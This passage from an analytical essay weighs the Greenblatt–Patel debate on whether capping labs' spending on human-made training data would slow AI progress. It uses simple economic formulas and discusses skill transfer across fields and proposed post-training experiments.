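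Greenblatt also says that spending on data isn't growing very fast, but this looks doubtful because Mercor earned 70% more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some of that growth probably came from customers who had left Scale, so it overstates the growth of the whole market.

### A cap of $100 million a year

After the debate, Greenblatt estimated that if each company's spending on having people make or label individual items were fixed at about $100 million a year, AI progress would be less than 25% slower. Research on data would not count towards the limit. At 25% slower, three years of progress would take four years.

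The estimate is easier to test as a formula. Suppose the speed of progress depends on annual spending on human-made data, D, in this way:

$$\text{speed} \propto D^{a}$$

The exponent a measures how strongly progress responds to spending, D. If cutting D from $1 billion to $100 million slows progress by 25%, then 0.1^a = 0.75, so a is about 0.125. Greenblatt said the slowdown would be less than 25%, which would put a below about 0.125. Raising spending from $100 million to $1 billion would then speed up progress by less than a third.

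Another way to estimate a is from the labs' budgets. If a lab divides its money well, the last dollar it spends on data brings as much progress as the last dollar it spends on compute. Otherwise it could progress faster by moving money from one to the other. Suppose speed is proportional to C^b × D^a, where C is spending on compute. Then the last dollars are equally useful when D/C = a/b. If a lab spends 20 times as much on compute as on data and the exponents add up to 1, a is 1/21, or about 0.048. If it spends 10 times as much, a is 1/11, or about 0.091.

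Here is how much each exponent would slow progress for three different cuts:

| Cut in annual spending on human-made data | a = 1/21 | a = 1/11 | a = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $250 million | 6% | 12% | 16% |
| $1 billion to $100 million | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| $8 billion to $100 million | 19% | 33% | 42% |

The top row matches Greenblatt's claim in the debate that removing the last two doublings of expert data would not make a huge difference. In the middle row, the spending ratios imply a slowdown of about 10 to 19%, within his limit of 25%. The bottom row uses the $8 billion that OpenAI reportedly planned to spend on experts and environments in 2030. A fixed cap would matter much more by then, so Greenblatt's estimate may not hold for long if spending grows that much.

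These estimates of the slowdown may be too high. Their exponents add up to 1, which implies that doubling both budgets doubles the speed of progress, but research usually has diminishing returns, which would make both exponents smaller. Counting researchers' pay as a third input would also reduce data's share. A lab that saved $900 million on data could also spend it on compute, which would reduce the slowdown from 10–19% to about 7–12%.

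If the formula is right, the budget calculation shows that Greenblatt's estimate is consistent with the labs' budgets. But it isn't independent support for the estimate, because it starts from the same fact as his main argument, which was that labs spend much more on researchers and computing than on data.

### The oil objection

Patel's best objection is that spending can be a poor guide to importance. Oil makes up about 1.5% of GDP, he says, but the economy would come to a halt without it. Human data could likewise be a small part of a lab's budget and still be essential.

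Greenblatt replied that this contradicts Patel's own argument about Mechanize. If an input can be important despite taking up a small share of the budget, then spending is a poor measure of importance, and Google's willingness to pay a high price doesn't show that expert data drive progress. Patel would do better to drop the argument from prices and keep the one about oil.

The effect of a cut depends on how easily something else can replace the missing data. In the power formula, compute can replace data fairly easily. At the other extreme, if each unit of progress needed a fixed amount of both, cutting data by 90% would slow progress by 90%, however cheap the data were.

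Economists also use formulas for cases in between. In one of them, a lab that keeps its compute but only a fraction d of its data progresses at this speed, compared with before:

$$\text{speed} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/d}$$

Here, s is data's share of spending before the cut. In this formula, compute and data replace each other half as easily as in the power formula: if data became 10% more expensive relative to compute, a lab would reduce its ratio of data to compute by about 5% instead of about 10%. With s = 1/21 and d = 0.1, the speed is 0.70, so progress slows by 30%. With s = 1/11, it slows by 45%. Both slowdowns are above Greenblatt's limit, although the budgets haven't changed. His estimate therefore depends on human data being fairly easy to replace.

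Human data seems easy to replace in programming, where models already generate large numbers of useful tasks, but harder to replace where no program can check the work. Generated rubrics produced about 60% of the improvement that human ones did in one comparison and roughly three quarters in another, which suggests they are a partial substitute. A single exponent for all of AI hides these differences between fields. A cap on human data could slow progress on legal work a lot while barely affecting programming.

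The oil example also describes a complete loss, whereas Greenblatt's cap would leave each company $100 million a year, enough to buy 100,000 tasks at $1,000 each. A country with 90% less oil would save it for aircraft and other uses that have no good substitute. Similarly, a lab could keep paying lawyers and doctors to write tasks and have models write the programming ones. In Mercor's own trial, only 874 tasks nearly doubled a model's score, so 100,000 well-chosen tasks could still improve models a lot.

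Patel also pointed out that labs can increase compute more easily than data. If a lab wants more good tasks but can't find them, an extra dollar spent on data is worth more than an extra dollar spent on compute, so data's share of spending understates its importance. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that quality control limits the supply. But a severe shortage should push up prices, and most tasks still cost less than the compute a lab uses to train on them.

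### Do skills carry over?

If a model gets better at law by practising accounting, a lab needs fewer lawyers to produce training data. Greenblatt expects a lot of this kind of transfer. He suspects that the environments used to train Mythos look very different from the work customers give it, and that its skills carry over to that work with the help of a small amount of realistic data.

He also thinks labs could train models specifically to learn quickly. A lab would build many environments in which the model has to understand an unfamiliar situation, use limited resources and learn from its mistakes. The model could later learn a job at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, while doing it, without any training data from the company. Greenblatt sees an early version of this in programming. He guesses that current models can understand a large code base in an hour about as well as a person could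 in a few weeks, whereas Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet could match only about a day of a person's effort.

Patel replied that very clever people aren't much use in fields they don't understand. For example, a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thought a good generalist with time to practise and talk to people would do fairly well. Patel called the amount of transfer between fields a crux and "an empirical question".

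Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Patel is wrong to predict progress by listing the skills for which labs will have data. He describes Patel's view as roughly that a model learns a skill only from examples of that skill, and can combine what it has learned only into modestly new things. Mowshowitz doesn't think even current models work like this, since they can already do many things that nobody had examples of an AI doing. If they learned to do these things from simpler examples, he sees no clear reason why that should stop working now. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he had already disputed Patel's reasons for expecting slower progress.

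This is a fair criticism of the strongest version of Patel's view. But Patel doesn't claim transfer is impossible, and after the debate he wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that very fast progress is plausible. The size of the transfer also matters, since a model may learn something about law from accounting but much more from 500 legal tasks. Forethought, which generally expects data shortages to slow AI progress without stopping it, says generalisation from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited. It thinks automating AI research may require data for most parts of a researcher's job, perhaps including recordings of researchers' screens.

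### Mathematics and cybersecurity

Greenblatt gives mathematics and cybersecurity as examples of transfer. He says Anthropic doesn't seem to hire many mathematicians or security experts to label data, but its models keep getting better at both.

Language models have made real gains in mathematics and security. Patel mentions that models have found counterexamples to mathematical conjectures, and says that progress can "come in like a flood" once every result can be checked automatically. The US government reportedly banned Anthropic's Fable for a time after it identified vulnerabilities in code that Amazon researchers had given it.

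However, Greenblatt's statement about hiring is only an impression, and mathematics has had annotators, including circe's friend R, who worked for Outlier. There is less public evidence about security experts, but there may be many of them, since job trackers can easily count them under software and IT.

Mathematics may provide better evidence about growth in spending. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought in early 2026 that the market for maths tasks might be shrinking. In September, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks. If labs were buying fewer maths tasks by then, progress continued anyway. But this evidence rests on one person's view of the market and one company's model, and OpenAI may have been buying more maths tasks.

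Automatic checking is also a rival explanation for the gains. Programs can check both proofs and attacks on computer systems, so a lab can train models directly on both tasks without relying on transfer from other fields or on many annotators. This supports Greenblatt's view that labs can make progress with little human data where machines can check the work. It is much weaker evidence about fields such as law or management, where machines usually can't check the work.

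Skill also seems to transfer only partly between fields where answers are easy to check. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but not in software engineering, according to Epoch AI. If skill transferred fully, the best model in one field would usually be the best in the other. Differences in how labs divide their effort could explain some of the gap.

Greenblatt cites essay writing as an example of progress in a field without automatic checks. He finds it hard to name any such field where models haven't improved a lot since GPT-4. But labs have paid many writers, including Katya at Mercor, to produce ideal answers and rubrics, so better essays don't show how much models would improve without these writers' work.

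A better test would need a field with no automatic checks and no paid data. Mercor's benchmark, which covers banking, consulting and law, could provide one. A lab could train one copy of a model on banking and consulting tasks, and another on the same number of tasks from all three fields. If the copy without legal tasks did almost as well in law as the other, labs could probably stop buying data in some fields. The experiment would be fairly cheap. However, Mercor's tasks share a format across fields, so some of the transfer might come from learning the format.

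### Greenblatt's two pipelines

Patel and Han's experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* covered only the text used for pre-training, so Greenblatt suggested a different one for post-training. Mythos 5 would build two post-training pipelines, both with access to data from the internet:

| | Methods | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | The best current ones | Very few |
| Pipeline B | Those of 2024 | Very many |

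Greenblatt expects pipeline A to do quite well. If he is right, better methods can make up for a lack of experts. But the comparison changes both the methods and the number of experts, so it can't show how much a lab would lose by cutting experts today. Measuring that loss would require comparing pipeline A with a third pipeline that uses current methods and many experts.

The test has another flaw if it is meant to explain past progress. Mythos was trained on expert data, so when it writes tasks, solutions and rubrics for pipeline A, it uses judgement that Anthropic has already paid people to supply. Pipeline A could therefore succeed with few new experts because it benefits from the work of many earlier ones. To avoid this, a lab would have to use a builder that was not trained on expert data, or trained using another model that was.

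This inheritance doesn't weaken the result as evidence that labs could cut spending on human data now, because a lab that stopped buying data tomorrow would still have Mythos and everything it had learned. The result could therefore support both Patel's view that experts were essential and Greenblatt's view that labs no longer need nearly as many.

Greenblatt pointed out that choosing which model to train is also difficult. If it is weaker than Mythos, it can learn from Mythos's outputs, and human experts will look unnecessary. But a frontier lab wants a model better than Mythos, so the test should start from a newer and stronger pre-trained model and include problems that Mythos can't solve.

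Beyond some point, human experts may not be able to help much either. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that people can easily supply. A lab whose data is below that ceiling can improve it by recording an expert's work or by having a model rebuild software that people wrote. Once the data reaches the ceiling, improving it further requires better examples than any that exist. Models could create these by thinking for a long time about each one, which takes a lot of computing. Experts can still contribute by setting hard problems and checking the answers, which is often easier than solving them.

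Forethought expects progress to slow once models pass this ceiling. As an illustration, it says each later step might take 50% longer. Labs would face this slowdown even if they kept buying as much human data. But Forethought adds that data in many areas has already been approaching the ceiling. If progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.
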